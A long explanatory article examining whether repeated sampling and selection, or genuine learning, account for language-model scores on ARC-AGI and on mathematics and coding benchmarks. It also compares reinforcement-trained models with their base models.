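Every model loses nearly all of its score if it is allowed only one program. So Claim A, that sampling and selection account for the scores, is true of these results when measured in points. Every model also did better with revisions than with the same number of independent samples. The weights and the budget were the same in both columns, so the gain must come from how the procedure chose drafts and what it put into the context.

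That is not clear evidence against Claim B, that a frozen model cannot learn in use, because revision does two things. It gives the model new information about what its program did wrong, and it concentrates the remaining attempts on the best drafts. The second would help even if the model only made small random changes. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to show the model a promising draft without its faulty output. Neither Greenblatt nor Pourcel and colleagues report such a test.

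In *Hypothesis Search*, Wang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write Python for 100 ARC training puzzles, a year before Greenblatt. Programs that passed all the examples almost always gave the right answer on the test input too, so wrong programs that pass were a smaller problem here than in the coding benchmarks with poor tests. Voting still missed some correct answers. After further training and with the programs of all five models pooled, Pourcel and colleagues solved 52% of the evaluation puzzles by voting, while at least one program gave the right output for 57%.

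### The claim to a record

Greenblatt's title claimed the state of the art, based on a previous best score of 34%. Readers soon pointed out that this score was for the private puzzles. The system that earned it had solved 52% of the public evaluation puzzles, slightly more than Greenblatt's system. Another reader put the best public score at 60% or higher. Greenblatt added a correction and wrote that he would not have claimed a record if he had known this.

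The two sets were meant to be equally difficult, but Chollet had made the private puzzles last and described them as more varied. The earlier systems may also have fitted the public puzzles too closely. ARC Prize then opened a leaderboard with 100 semi-private puzzles, which are unpublished, though entrants may send them to commercial models. Greenblatt's method solved 43% of them and took first place. The system that held the record on the private puzzles had no reported score on this set, so it remained unclear which system was ahead in June 2024.

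### Berman's evolutionary version

Jeremy Berman, a software entrepreneur, extended Greenblatt's revision step and raised the semi-private record to 53.6% in December 2024. He used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, which scored 14% without such help, according to ARC Prize.

Berman's *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes how the model wrote up to 500 Python functions per puzzle over four generations. The software ranked functions by how many examples they solved completely, then by how many cells they got right in the others. The model then received the best functions, called "parents", along with their errors, and tried to improve them. If thirty functions solve the first two examples and another solves only the third, this ranking will discard the one with the missing idea, and later generations may stop improving. Berman therefore also used prompts that combined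 several parents, including, where possible, at least one that solved each example.

He tested whether the generations helped by making 200 calls for each of 60 training puzzles. One generation of 200 functions solved 42 puzzles, and four generations of 50 solved 45. The three-puzzle difference could easily be chance. Stronger evidence is that 19 of the 45 solutions came from the later generations, and that the single large batch often contained functions whose output was wrong in only one or two cells.

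Berman thought that language models make educated guesses and only imitate deduction, citing the many false statements in the reasoning that came with the programs. He also noted that ARC is unusual because its examples make a guess easy to check. Most reasoning can't be checked this way, and a model that judges arguments would have the same weaknesses as the one that writes them. One can therefore accept that large-scale sampling works on ARC and still doubt, as Berman did, that it leads to general intelligence.

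### Greenblatt's three claims

Greenblatt argued that his result forces people to give up at least one of three claims:

1. Solving half of the ARC evaluation puzzles requires at least a little learning on each puzzle while the system runs.
2. Selecting among about 6,000 programs does not count as learning.
3. Language models never learn while they run.

If the puzzles require learning and selection is not learning, then the model must have learned something. Greenblatt accepted both premises but rejected the conclusion.

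Program searches that use hand-written functions suggest that ARC does not require learning. Icecuber's brute-force search, which won the 2020 competition, combined 142 hand-written grid functions, according to *ConceptSearch* (2024). Most searches of this kind scored under 10%, according to *MADIL* (2025), a later study of program search on ARC. On the 100 training puzzles that Wang and colleagues used, Icecuber's program solved 43%, while their best fully automatic method with GPT-4 solved 30%. In the October 2024 talk *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, Chollet and Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize, said that a combination of such hand-written searches could solve nearly half of ARC.

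These programs contain no language model and only search at run time. Either their search counts as learning, in which case selecting among sampled programs seems to count too, or half of ARC can be solved without learning. Counting a search through millions of programs as learning, but not a search through thousands, would imply that a system learns more when its guesses are worse, because it then has to search more programs.

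Greenblatt saw part of this problem. He wrote that his main doubts about the first claim concerned brute-force search in a specially designed language and training on masses of similar puzzles, and that both applied much less to GPT-4o writing ordinary Python. So he needs the narrower claim that a system nobody has prepared for ARC must learn something from each puzzle. Icecuber's 142 functions were a great deal of preparation, and it is unknown whether GPT-4o received something comparable in training.

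**Is selection learning?** Greenblatt's second claim is the best supported, because selection can multiply the chance of getting a correct program by at most the number of samples. He wrote, "if you did best-of-6k for random python programs, this would not work!" Selection helps only if the model already has a realistic chance of writing a correct program. This limit doesn't apply to the revisions, because their prompts depend on earlier selections, but the method solved 37% of the puzzles without them.

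*HYSYNTH* (Barke, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how wrong programs can be close to correct. In one ARC puzzle, grey objects take the colour of a single coloured cell next to them. The researchers described a small programming language in the prompt and asked GPT-4o for ten programs. All ten were wrong, but nearly all used the operations for recolouring, reading a colour and finding a neighbour, and none used irrelevant ones such as moving or rotating. An ordinary search tried about 450,000 programs before solving the puzzle, while a search that favoured the operations GPT-4o used most needed about 220,000. Halving the search is a gain of only one bit, but the method used only the frequency of each operation and ignored how GPT-4o had combined them.

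Greenblatt's results rule out the possibility that GPT-4o wrote much the same programs whatever puzzle it saw. In the comments on the post at Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where he works, he reported that 128 samples per puzzle solved 47% of training puzzles and 26% of evaluation puzzles. Each set has 400 puzzles, so about 290 of the 800 were solved. If the model had ignored the puzzle, one batch of 128 programs would have done as well as any other on all 800. Each puzzle has its own rule, so that batch could have solved about 128 puzzles at most. Using separate prompts for the two kinds of puzzle doubles the limit to 256, but reaching it would require every program to be correct for a different puzzle, and most of the programs were wrong.

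So reading about a puzzle made GPT-4o much more likely to write a correct program for it. This is adaptation, the weaker kind of learning, in a frozen model. If "never learn" means "never adapt", Greenblatt was right to reject the third claim.

Chollet meant something else by "learning". In the October talk, he said that what people call in-context learning is only retrieval. Retrieval would also pass the test above, because it too depends on the puzzle. To refute Chollet, Greenblatt's argument has to use "learning" to mean acquiring a rule that was absent from training. The first claim then becomes that half of ARC requires acquiring new rules, which nobody had shown for GPT-4o. Greenblatt varied the number of samples, the prompt format and the revisions, but testing Claim B would require varying the puzzle's examples while holding the rest fixed, and he never did this.

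### Did GPT-4o see the puzzles in training?

The public ARC puzzles have been on GitHub for years, so GPT-4o's training data almost certainly included them. Greenblatt acknowledged that his argument would fail if much of the score came from remembered answers, but thought this very unlikely.

The semi-private result supports him. According to Knoop and Chollet, that entry drew 2,048 programs per puzzle, a quarter of the original number, and still solved 43% of the semi-private puzzles, which GPT-4o could not have found online. If memorised answers had produced most of the 50% on the public set, the score should have fallen much further. The comparison is rough, because the two sets may differ in difficulty and a score on 100 puzzles has a wide margin of error.

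A commenter at Redwood Research suggested a subtler kind of leak. People have also uploaded their ARC solvers to GitHub, and a model trained on that code would know which operations such puzzles tend to need. The commenter expected this knowledge to fail on unpublished puzzles, but it might not, since Icecuber's functions solved a fifth of the private set. The semi-private score makes it unlikely that the model remembered answers, but the model could still have remembered useful operations, as Chollet's theory requires. The HYSYNTH example is slight evidence against this explanation, since GPT-4o chose the right operations from a language it had only just read about. But that was one puzzle, and the operations had descriptive names.

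### How much credit belongs to Greenblatt?

Several readers objected that the intelligence in the system was Greenblatt's. He had worked out how to present the grids, written the model examples and designed the revision step. One commenter compared working with a language model to coaching a junior programmer who forgets everything between conversations, and suggested that only the model and the teaching material together could be said to learn.

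Greenblatt accepted part of the credit, but argued that teaching a child does not make the child's later work the teacher's. He said that much of his effort went into making up for GPT-4o's poor vision, and that the method would not work without GPT-4o or a similar model. The results from Pourcel and colleagues support this last point. They used the same procedure for all five models, and with 6,000 samples the scores ranged from under 6% to almost 20%.

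Greenblatt's help was also the same for every puzzle of a given type. He could not have written the rule of any test puzzle into the prompt, so anything specific to a puzzle came from GPT-4o's reading of it. The objection still has some force because general help can contribute a lot, as Icecuber's functions show. Greenblatt's score clearly does not measure what GPT-4o can do unaided.

Greenblatt found that GPT-4o often misread the grids and constantly made small coding errors, such as being off by one cell, whereas Chollet's argument from ARC assumed that language models have no trouble reading the grids. Wang and colleagues had found something similar with GPT-4. When they gave it a correct description of each rule, written by a person, it still solved only 45 of 100 puzzles, even with eight programs per rule and three rounds of corrections. Some descriptions may have been hard to follow,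 but because the model often failed even when it didn't have to find the rule, it is difficult to treat a low ARC score as a pure measure of rule-finding.

### Are thousands of attempts just luck?

Another commenter at Redwood Research thought that 5,000 attempts per puzzle was closer to luck than to reasoning, but granted that the model must have some idea of the solution and offered to reconsider if the method worked with fewer than 500 programs. Greenblatt replied with the scores for 128 samples, 26% and 47%. He later reported that an improved version solved 36% of the evaluation puzzles with about 256 samples and only two submissions.

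Random code would almost never succeed in so few attempts, so luck is a poor description of these results. The number of attempts needed also depends on the model. In the comparison by Pourcel and colleagues, the newer Claude 4 Sonnet solved 20.75% of the evaluation puzzles with a single program each, slightly more than Mistral Large 2 solved with 6,000 samples.

Knoop and Chollet make a better version of the complaint, about efficiency. A person looking at an ARC puzzle thinks of a couple of possible rules and checks them. The two estimated that Greenblatt's approach would need more than 100 million programs per puzzle to beat the benchmark. Greenblatt's own trend gives a similar figure. His approach scored 43% at 2,048 samples and gained 3 points per doubling, so reaching the prize target of 85% would take 14 doublings, or about 34 million programs. Their criticism is serious on Chollet's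 terms, since he defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills.

They are less convincing when they treat the curve itself as evidence of brute force, since any source of guesses can produce a similar curve.

### Had Chollet recommended this method?

Some of Chollet's supporters argued that the result confirmed his view. A language model with a code interpreter is "neurosymbolic", meaning that it joins a neural network to explicit symbolic programs, and Chollet had long said ARC would need such a combination. He agreed with them, and in remarks a commenter copied under Greenblatt's post, he said that generating many programs, running each one and keeping those that work is program synthesis. The October talk recommended the combination to competitors.

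Greenblatt answered that if any use of a Python interpreter makes a system neurosymbolic, the claim that such systems are necessary is not very interesting. By that standard, one could say that evolution failed to produce intelligent software engineers, because people also program much worse without an interpreter. A commenter replied that the claim still has content, since a language model that scored highly by writing the answer grids directly would refute it. This is right and makes Chollet's position testable. Berman has since moved some way in this direction by replacing the Python functions with instructions in plain English, which no interpreter can run, as he describes in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*. By then an early version of OpenAI's o3 had beaten his first record.

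The division of labour matters more than the label. In HYSYNTH, GPT-4o indicated which operations looked useful, and a conventional search combined them. That fits Chollet's picture, in which the network provides intuition and the search does the reasoning. In Greenblatt's system, GPT-4o wrote each program in full, and the interpreter only ran it and returned the output. So when a puzzle needed a new combination of the kind Chollet would call reasoning in the stronger sense, the language model produced it, usually after a great many failed attempts.

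## Repeated sampling on mathematics and coding benchmarks

A month after Greenblatt's post, *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) measured coverage on five benchmarks with up to 10,000 independent samples per problem. The prompt for each problem stayed the same and never included the model's earlier attempts. Only the number of samples varied, which makes this the right experiment for Claim A.

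Two of the benchmarks, GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH, require a short final answer. The other three have an automatic check. In MiniF2F-MATH, the model writes a formal proof, which the proof checker Lean checks. In CodeContests, it writes a program for a contest problem, and hidden tests check the program. SWE-bench Lite consists of real bugs reported in open-source software. Each sample is a whole session in which the model reads and edits the code, and the project's own tests check the repair.

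| Model | Benchmark | One sample | Many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |
| All eight Pythia models | CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000) |

With 250 attempts per problem, a weaker model solved 56% of SWE-bench Lite, more than the 43% that the best system of the time solved in one attempt. Sampling could also save money, since five DeepSeek attempts per problem solved 29.6% of the benchmark for about $11, while single attempts by GPT-4o solved 24% for $39. The 56% figure assumes perfect selection, because the same tests both picked out the successful repair and graded it. About 11% of the problems also had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same repair, but excluding those problems hardly changed the scores.

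Within a family of models, the coverage curves have nearly the same shape on a logarithmic scale and differ mainly by a horizontal shift. If a larger model needs a tenth as many samples as a smaller one to reach 20% coverage, it also needs about a tenth as many to reach 40%.

The Pythia models are the exception on CodeContests. Each wrote more than a million programs, and none passed, although they had the same tests and the same 10,000 attempts per problem as Gemma-2B. The largest Pythia model has about six times as many weights as Gemma-2B, so size doesn't explain the failure. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. Whatever the cause, the failure counts against a simple version of Claim A in which selection explains the success and any source of guesses will do, because the Pythia models produced no correct programs to select.

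It is odd, then, that Pythia-160M, a tiny model by current standards, reached 57% on competition mathematics.

### Guessing without reading the problem

*Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2024) compared the models with a baseline that doesn't use the question. The baseline ranks final answers by how often they occur in the training part of MATH and submits them in that order for every problem. Its first 1,000 answers included the correct one for 73% of the same 128 test problems, which was better than every Pythia model.

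For Llama-3-70B, a much stronger model, 1,000 samples gave 97% coverage, while ten samples followed by 990 answers from the list gave 91%. Yona and colleagues suggest that a model either knows the answer or can do little better than an informed guess. That is slightly too strong, since at least 6% of all the problems were solved only with the full 1,000 samples. The list also has an unfair advantage, because it never repeats an answer and a model often does. An answer's presence on the list doesn't show that Llama guessed it. But the comparison shows that high coverage on MATH needs very little reasoning.

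Yona and colleagues then read ten Pythia-12B solutions that ended in the correct answer, and found faulty reasoning in nine. In one problem, Josh and Mike live 13 miles apart and cycle towards each other until they meet. Josh rides for twice as long as Mike at four fifths of Mike's speed, and the question is how far Mike rode. If Mike rode $x$ miles, Josh rode $2\times0.8x=1.6x$, so $2.6x=13$ and $x=5$. Pythia also answered 5, but it wrote that Josh had ridden $2\cdot5=10$ miles and that $10=4x$, which gives $x=2.5$.

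Stronger models seem to guess less. Brown and colleagues graded 105 solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct that reached the listed answer on GSM8K, and more than 90% were valid. They looked separately at problems that the model solved at most a tenth of the time, where luck should matter most. Of 15 solutions to these problems, 11 were valid and one was not. The other three were marked correct because they matched a wrong answer listed for one problem. The larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave that wrong answer in 10,000 attempts, so the problem counted against its coverage.

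Guessing distorts coverage more when there are fewer possible answers. On a four-option test, ten random guesses include the right option 94% of the time. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 different guesses always include the correct one.

No such list exists for programs or proofs. A contest program has to give the right output on many inputs, and the thousand most common programs in a training set would solve almost none of the problems. In a formal proof, every step has to be valid. So luck of this kind cannot explain much of the 7.1% on CodeContests or the 56% on SWE-bench Lite. Some wrong programs still pass weak tests, and for 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, the tests rejected at least one program listed as correct.

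### Finding the correct sample

High coverage on MATH is also hard to use, because someone who needs the answer has no answer key for picking out a correct sample. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.4% at 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing an answer without the key: taking the most common one, taking the one that a reward model (a network trained to score answers) rated highest, and weighting the votes by those scores. The largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. At 10,000 samples, then, that method chose a wrong answer on more than half of the problems even though a correct one was among the samples.

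The extra coverage comes from problems whose correct answers are too rare among the samples to win a vote. Even an excellent judge of reasoning could not close the whole gap between coverage and voting accuracy, because it would reject correct answers that were lucky guesses with nonsensical working.

Voting can be less accurate than taking a single sample. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. A vote over 64 samples is then right only about 3% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting lowered the accuracy of small models on most of a set of difficult science problems.

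Language models make more similar errors when they reason, writing a long chain of thought before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with Qwen3, an open-weight model whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing its weights. On 500 MATH problems, two wrong answers to the same problem from the 8-billion-weight version agreed 38% of the time with reasoning off and 51% with it on. Agreement rose in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks and two model sizes.

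Across eight models, voting over eight samples raised MATH accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for the reasoning models and 3.5 for the others. Voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups, but the reasoning models gained less because they had fewer errors to correct. Althoubi also tried weighting votes by seven measures of the model's confidence, and none reliably beat a plain count.

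Voting has even less to correct on the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that leading models gave the same answer in all five samples on 89–95% of 1,037 questions, and that their wrong answers were usually unanimous. Voting corrected GPT-5's answers on 18 questions and raised small models' scores by 3.9 to 4.9 points.

### Models as judges

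Language model judges have narrowed the gap considerably since 2024. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 judges and reward models into a system called Weaver, which gives more weight to the reliable ones. Weaver estimates reliability largely from how the judges agree with one another, using correct labels for about 1% of the data. Llama 3.3 70B generated 100 answers per question.

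| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | 78.0% | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Perfect selector | 98.6% | 81.0% | 91.9% |

On average, Weaver achieved about four fifths of the improvement that a perfect selector would have. But three of the four tests are multiple choice, including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Choosing among samples that cover the options is much the same task as answering the question, and the judges include models as large as the one that wrote the answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the judges' knowledge of science. The perfect selector's 81% is also an odd standard for comparison, since 100 random picks among four options would cover almost every question. Llama's coverage is lower because none of its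 samples chose the right option on about a fifth of the questions.

Weaver also did well on MATH-500, which is the better test. It had trouble on a harder set of competition problems where few samples were correct. A claim about rare successes depends most on selection in such cases.

A model can also judge its own solutions. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models judge solutions better by comparing two side by side than by scoring each alone, which often gives high scores to plausible wrong answers. Its method runs a tournament that pairs solutions with similar scores, and this raised accuracy by up to 10% over scoring them separately. Asking the model to merge several solutions into one was riskier, because each round lost correct solutions and reduced coverage.

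Results on software repair vary a lot. *SWE-World* (2026) describes a judge trained to predict the test report for each proposed repair. Using it to choose among eight attempts raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, another set of real software faults, from 55.0% to 68.2%. Two earlier judges reached only about 59.5%. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), on NVIDIA's open models, reports gains of 1.1 to 2.4 points on three versions of SWE-bench when a model checked three of its own attempts and chose one. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the same method closed about 70% of the gap between making one attempt and always picking the best of three. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested models on search, coding, reasoning and tool use. Their coverage rose with more attempts, but they often failed to pick the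 successful one.

### What extra attempts add to newer models

FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, is better for measuring coverage because most of its answers are large integers or complicated expressions, which are hard to guess. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on the main set. A single run solved 29% of the problems on average, and the 32 runs together solved 46%. The first doubling of the number of runs added 5.4 percentage points, and the last added only 1.5. Epoch then ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none of them.

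Epoch AI estimated from these figures that GPT-5 would solve fewer than 50% of the problems however many attempts it made, and that all the models of the time together would solve fewer than 70%. Errors in the benchmark probably lowered these ceilings, since a model gets no credit for a correct solution if the answer key is wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

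Newer models passed the estimate for GPT-5 without many attempts. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the main set. GPT-5 scored lower than that even with 32 runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark.

Some of this progress comes from newer models reliably solving problems that earlier models solved only occasionally. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 Tier 4 problems, 11 of which some model had already solved at least once and four of which no model had solved before. Many samples from one model can therefore roughly preview what the next model will solve in a single attempt, but they don't set a limit on it.

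Extra attempts still help the newest models on some tasks. On SRE-Bench, which asks a model to work out what a program does without its source code, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 55.9% to 68.7%. Three more attempts removed 93% of Astra's failures, which were mostly occasional errors on tasks it could solve, but only 29% of Sol's. If every task had been equally hard for Sol, it would have solved 96% within four attempts, so most of its failures were on tasks that it rarely or never solved.

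### Several attempts or one long one

A model can also use extra computation to think for longer or revise its earlier answers. Researchers call this sequential sampling, whereas parallel sampling uses independent attempts. Two comparisons of the two methods reached opposite results.

*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods at the same number of solutions. Parallel sampling was more accurate on both AIME and programming problems with Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1. Sequential sampling did worse because the models explored less. Once they were shown an earlier solution, their reasoning was shorter and they often produced nearly the same solution again. The longer prompt was not the cause, since adding 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code left Gemini 2.5 Flash's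 accuracy on programming problems at about 63%, compared with 62% without it.

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, gave sequential and parallel sampling the same number of tokens, and sequential sampling won in 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest gap was on 30 AIME problems, where Qwen3-235B solved 76.7% by revising and 30.0% by voting over parallel attempts. However, each attempt could use at most 4,096 tokens, and hard AIME problems often need more. Many parallel attempts may therefore have stopped partway, whereas a sequential attempt could continue from the previous one. Gu and colleagues set no such limit, but their later sequential attempts were shorter and so used less computation, which put the sequential method at a disadvantage.

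The two results are compatible if each attempt needs enough tokens to finish the problem, and any computation beyond that is better spent on independent attempts. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) supports the first condition. On a long task in which each step depended on the last, voting over many short answers from Gemma 3 did far worse than one chain of thought with the same number of tokens, because short attempts can't divide up work that must be done in order. However, Li, Ming and colleagues found that agents' scores levelled off or fell when the agents had to keep working, so longer attempts are not always better.

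### Consequences for the two claims

Whether Claim A holds depends on the model and the check. Selection accounts for nearly all of Gemma-2B's 7.1% on CodeContests and most of DeepSeek's 56% on SWE-bench Lite. It accounts for very little of leading models' LSAT scores and about 11 of GPT-6 Astra's 99 points on SRE-Bench. So Claim A is false as a general explanation of current scores, if only complete answers count as attempts and those a model drops within a chain of thought do not.

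The same experiments can't test Claim B, because every parallel sample starts from the same context, and memory and learning can produce the same coverage curve. Sequential sampling comes closer to testing it because the context changes between attempts. In one version of the programming experiment, Gu and colleagues showed the model the errors its last program had produced on the public tests. On one problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept failing the same test and submitted an identical program on its fifth, seventh and eighth attempts. This is poor adaptation, but it is only one case. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved over successive attempts when it saw only its latest solution, but it did so with and without the error messages, so this isn't clear evidence that it learned from its mistakes.

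## Base models given many samples compared with models trained to reason

Leading models now solve many problems in a single attempt, so choosing among their answers can explain little of their success. A defender of Claim A can reply that the choosing now happens during training. Companies start with a base model, which has only learned to predict text, let it attempt many problems, and adjust its weights to favour the attempts that succeeded. The strongest form of Claim A is then that training for reasoning only makes a model produce on its first try what its base model would have produced within many tries.

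If this is right, a base model given enough samples should solve every problem that its trained version can. Since 2025, several groups have tested this prediction by sampling both models hundreds or thousands of times per problem.

### Training on answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the usual way to train a model to reason. It repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to one problem, for example eight.
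2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Each answer gets a score for how far its reward is above or below the average of the group.
4. The weights change slightly, so that answers with positive scores become more likely and answers with negative scores less likely.

GRPO, the most common version, divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the problem has no effect on the weights. The method can therefore reinforce a solution only after the model has produced it. When the chance of success is 1 in 1,000, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain a correct answer.

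Many versions also penalise the model for drifting away from its base. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, write the two goals as one objective. Here $q(y)$ is the base model's probability of answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ is the trained model's, $R(y)$ is the reward, and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[R(y)-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}\right]$$

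The ideal solution makes $\pi(y)$ proportional to $q(y)\,e^{\beta R(y)}$, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^\beta$. If that factor is 1,000, a success rate of 1 in 1,000 becomes about 50%, but a rate of zero stays at zero. Such training would be pure selection and would never make a model worse at any problem. Real training can make a model worse at some problems because one set of weights handles them all, and a change that helps with one may help or harm the others.

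### The base model catches up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after this kind of training. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, and Llama-3.1-8B, on six benchmarks ranging from school arithmetic to AIME. They also tested code and problems with pictures, using starting models that already had some further training. The largest $k$ was usually 128 or 1,024.

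With one sample, the trained models did better on every benchmark. As the number of samples, $k$, grew, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 percentage points at $k=128$.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, so that they could follow the change step by step. They used 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, and tested on 821 others and on MATH-500:

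| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 sample | Omni-MATH, 256 samples | MATH-500, 1 sample | MATH-500, 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The first 150 steps brought most of the gain in accuracy and barely reduced coverage. The next 300 steps added 3 points of accuracy on Omni-MATH but lowered coverage by more than 4 points. Training doesn't always reduce coverage, however. Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms, and three of them ended with higher coverage than the base model on the Omni-MATH test problems, by at most 0.6 points. All six did on MATH-500, by at most 1.2 points. The more reliable finding is that all six algorithms more than doubled accuracy on both tests, while coverage changed by about 2 points at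 most.

An example with three problems shows how a model can become much more accurate on single samples and still do worse than its base model when both are given many samples. The first three columns of numbers give the chance that one sample is correct.

| Model | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Average, 1 sample | Average, 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.97 |
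| Trained | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

With 256 samples, both models are almost certain to solve the first two problems, so their large difference in reliability no longer matters. The base model also has a 92% chance of solving the third problem, because $1-0.99^{256}=0.92$. The curves cross at 28 samples.

The curves cross because of the third problem. If training had left its success rate at 0.01, the trained model would never have fallen behind. If the rate had dropped to 0.001 instead of zero, the trained model would still score lower at 256 samples, with an average of 0.74, but it would nearly always solve the problem within a few thousand samples. Crossing curves therefore show that some success rates fell, but not that the trained model can no longer solve those problems or that it has gained nothing elsewhere.

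Comparing the models problem by problem shows whether the trained model solved any that the base model did not. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not. In a 2025 conference talk, Yue and colleagues reported the same pattern for Magistral-medium, a much stronger model from the French company Mistral, but called that experiment preliminary.

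### Were the solutions themselves already likely?

A base model might solve the same problems as its trained version by quite different routes. Yue and colleagues therefore measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions. They used perplexity, which for a solution with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$ to a problem $x$ is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln P(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\right)$$

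A text has low perplexity under a model when the model assigns it high probability. For two AIME problems, researchers collected 16 solutions each from the base model and the trained model. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, similar to the base model's own most typical solutions.

This supports the selection view less than it seems to, both because it covers only two problems and because perplexity averages over all tokens. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one decisive word to which the base model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000. That word makes the whole solution a thousand times less likely but raises the perplexity by only 0.7%. A solution can therefore have an ordinary perplexity even if the base model would hardly ever make its key step.

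Yue and colleagues' comparison with distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, is more informative. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had higher coverage than its base model at every $k$ they tested. So training can raise coverage, and this method of measuring it can detect the increase. Wu and colleagues found a similar contrast when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in two ways on the same problems. Imitating given solutions maintained or raised coverage on all six mathematics benchmarks, while reinforcement learning lowered it on four.

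However, DeepSeek-R1 was itself trained with reinforcement learning. The distilled model got its new abilities from DeepSeek-R1, but the comparison doesn't show whether those abilities came from reinforcement learning or from DeepSeek-R1's much larger base model.

### Getting more from an untrained model

If training only concentrates probability on answers that are already likely under the base model, a better sampling method might achieve the same result without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by sampling from the power distribution, in which the probability of a complete answer is proportional to $p(y)^\alpha$, where $p(y)$ is its probability under the base model. They set $\alpha=4$, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

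Lowering the temperature has a different effect, because it sharpens one token at a time. Suppose one possible answer begins with A and has probability 0.4, while three begin with B and have probability 0.2 each. B is the more likely first token, by 0.6 to 0.4, and sharpening that choice alone with $\alpha=4$ raises its probability to 0.84. The power distribution sharpens the probabilities of complete answers instead, which gives A a probability of 0.84. It therefore gives less weight to likely first tokens that lead only to unlikely answers.

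Sampling from this distribution exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all possible texts. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method from physics. The program writes 192 tokens, picks a random point in the text so far, and has the model rewrite everything after it. It accepts the new text $y'$ in place of the old text $y$ with probability

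$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(y')^\alpha\,g(y\mid y')}{p(y)^\alpha\,g(y'\mid y)}\right\}$$

where $g(y'\mid y)$ is the chance of proposing $y'$ when the current text is $y$. After ten such attempts it writes the next 192 tokens and starts again. The result is a single answer, and no step uses an answer key. On MATH-500 the procedure generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

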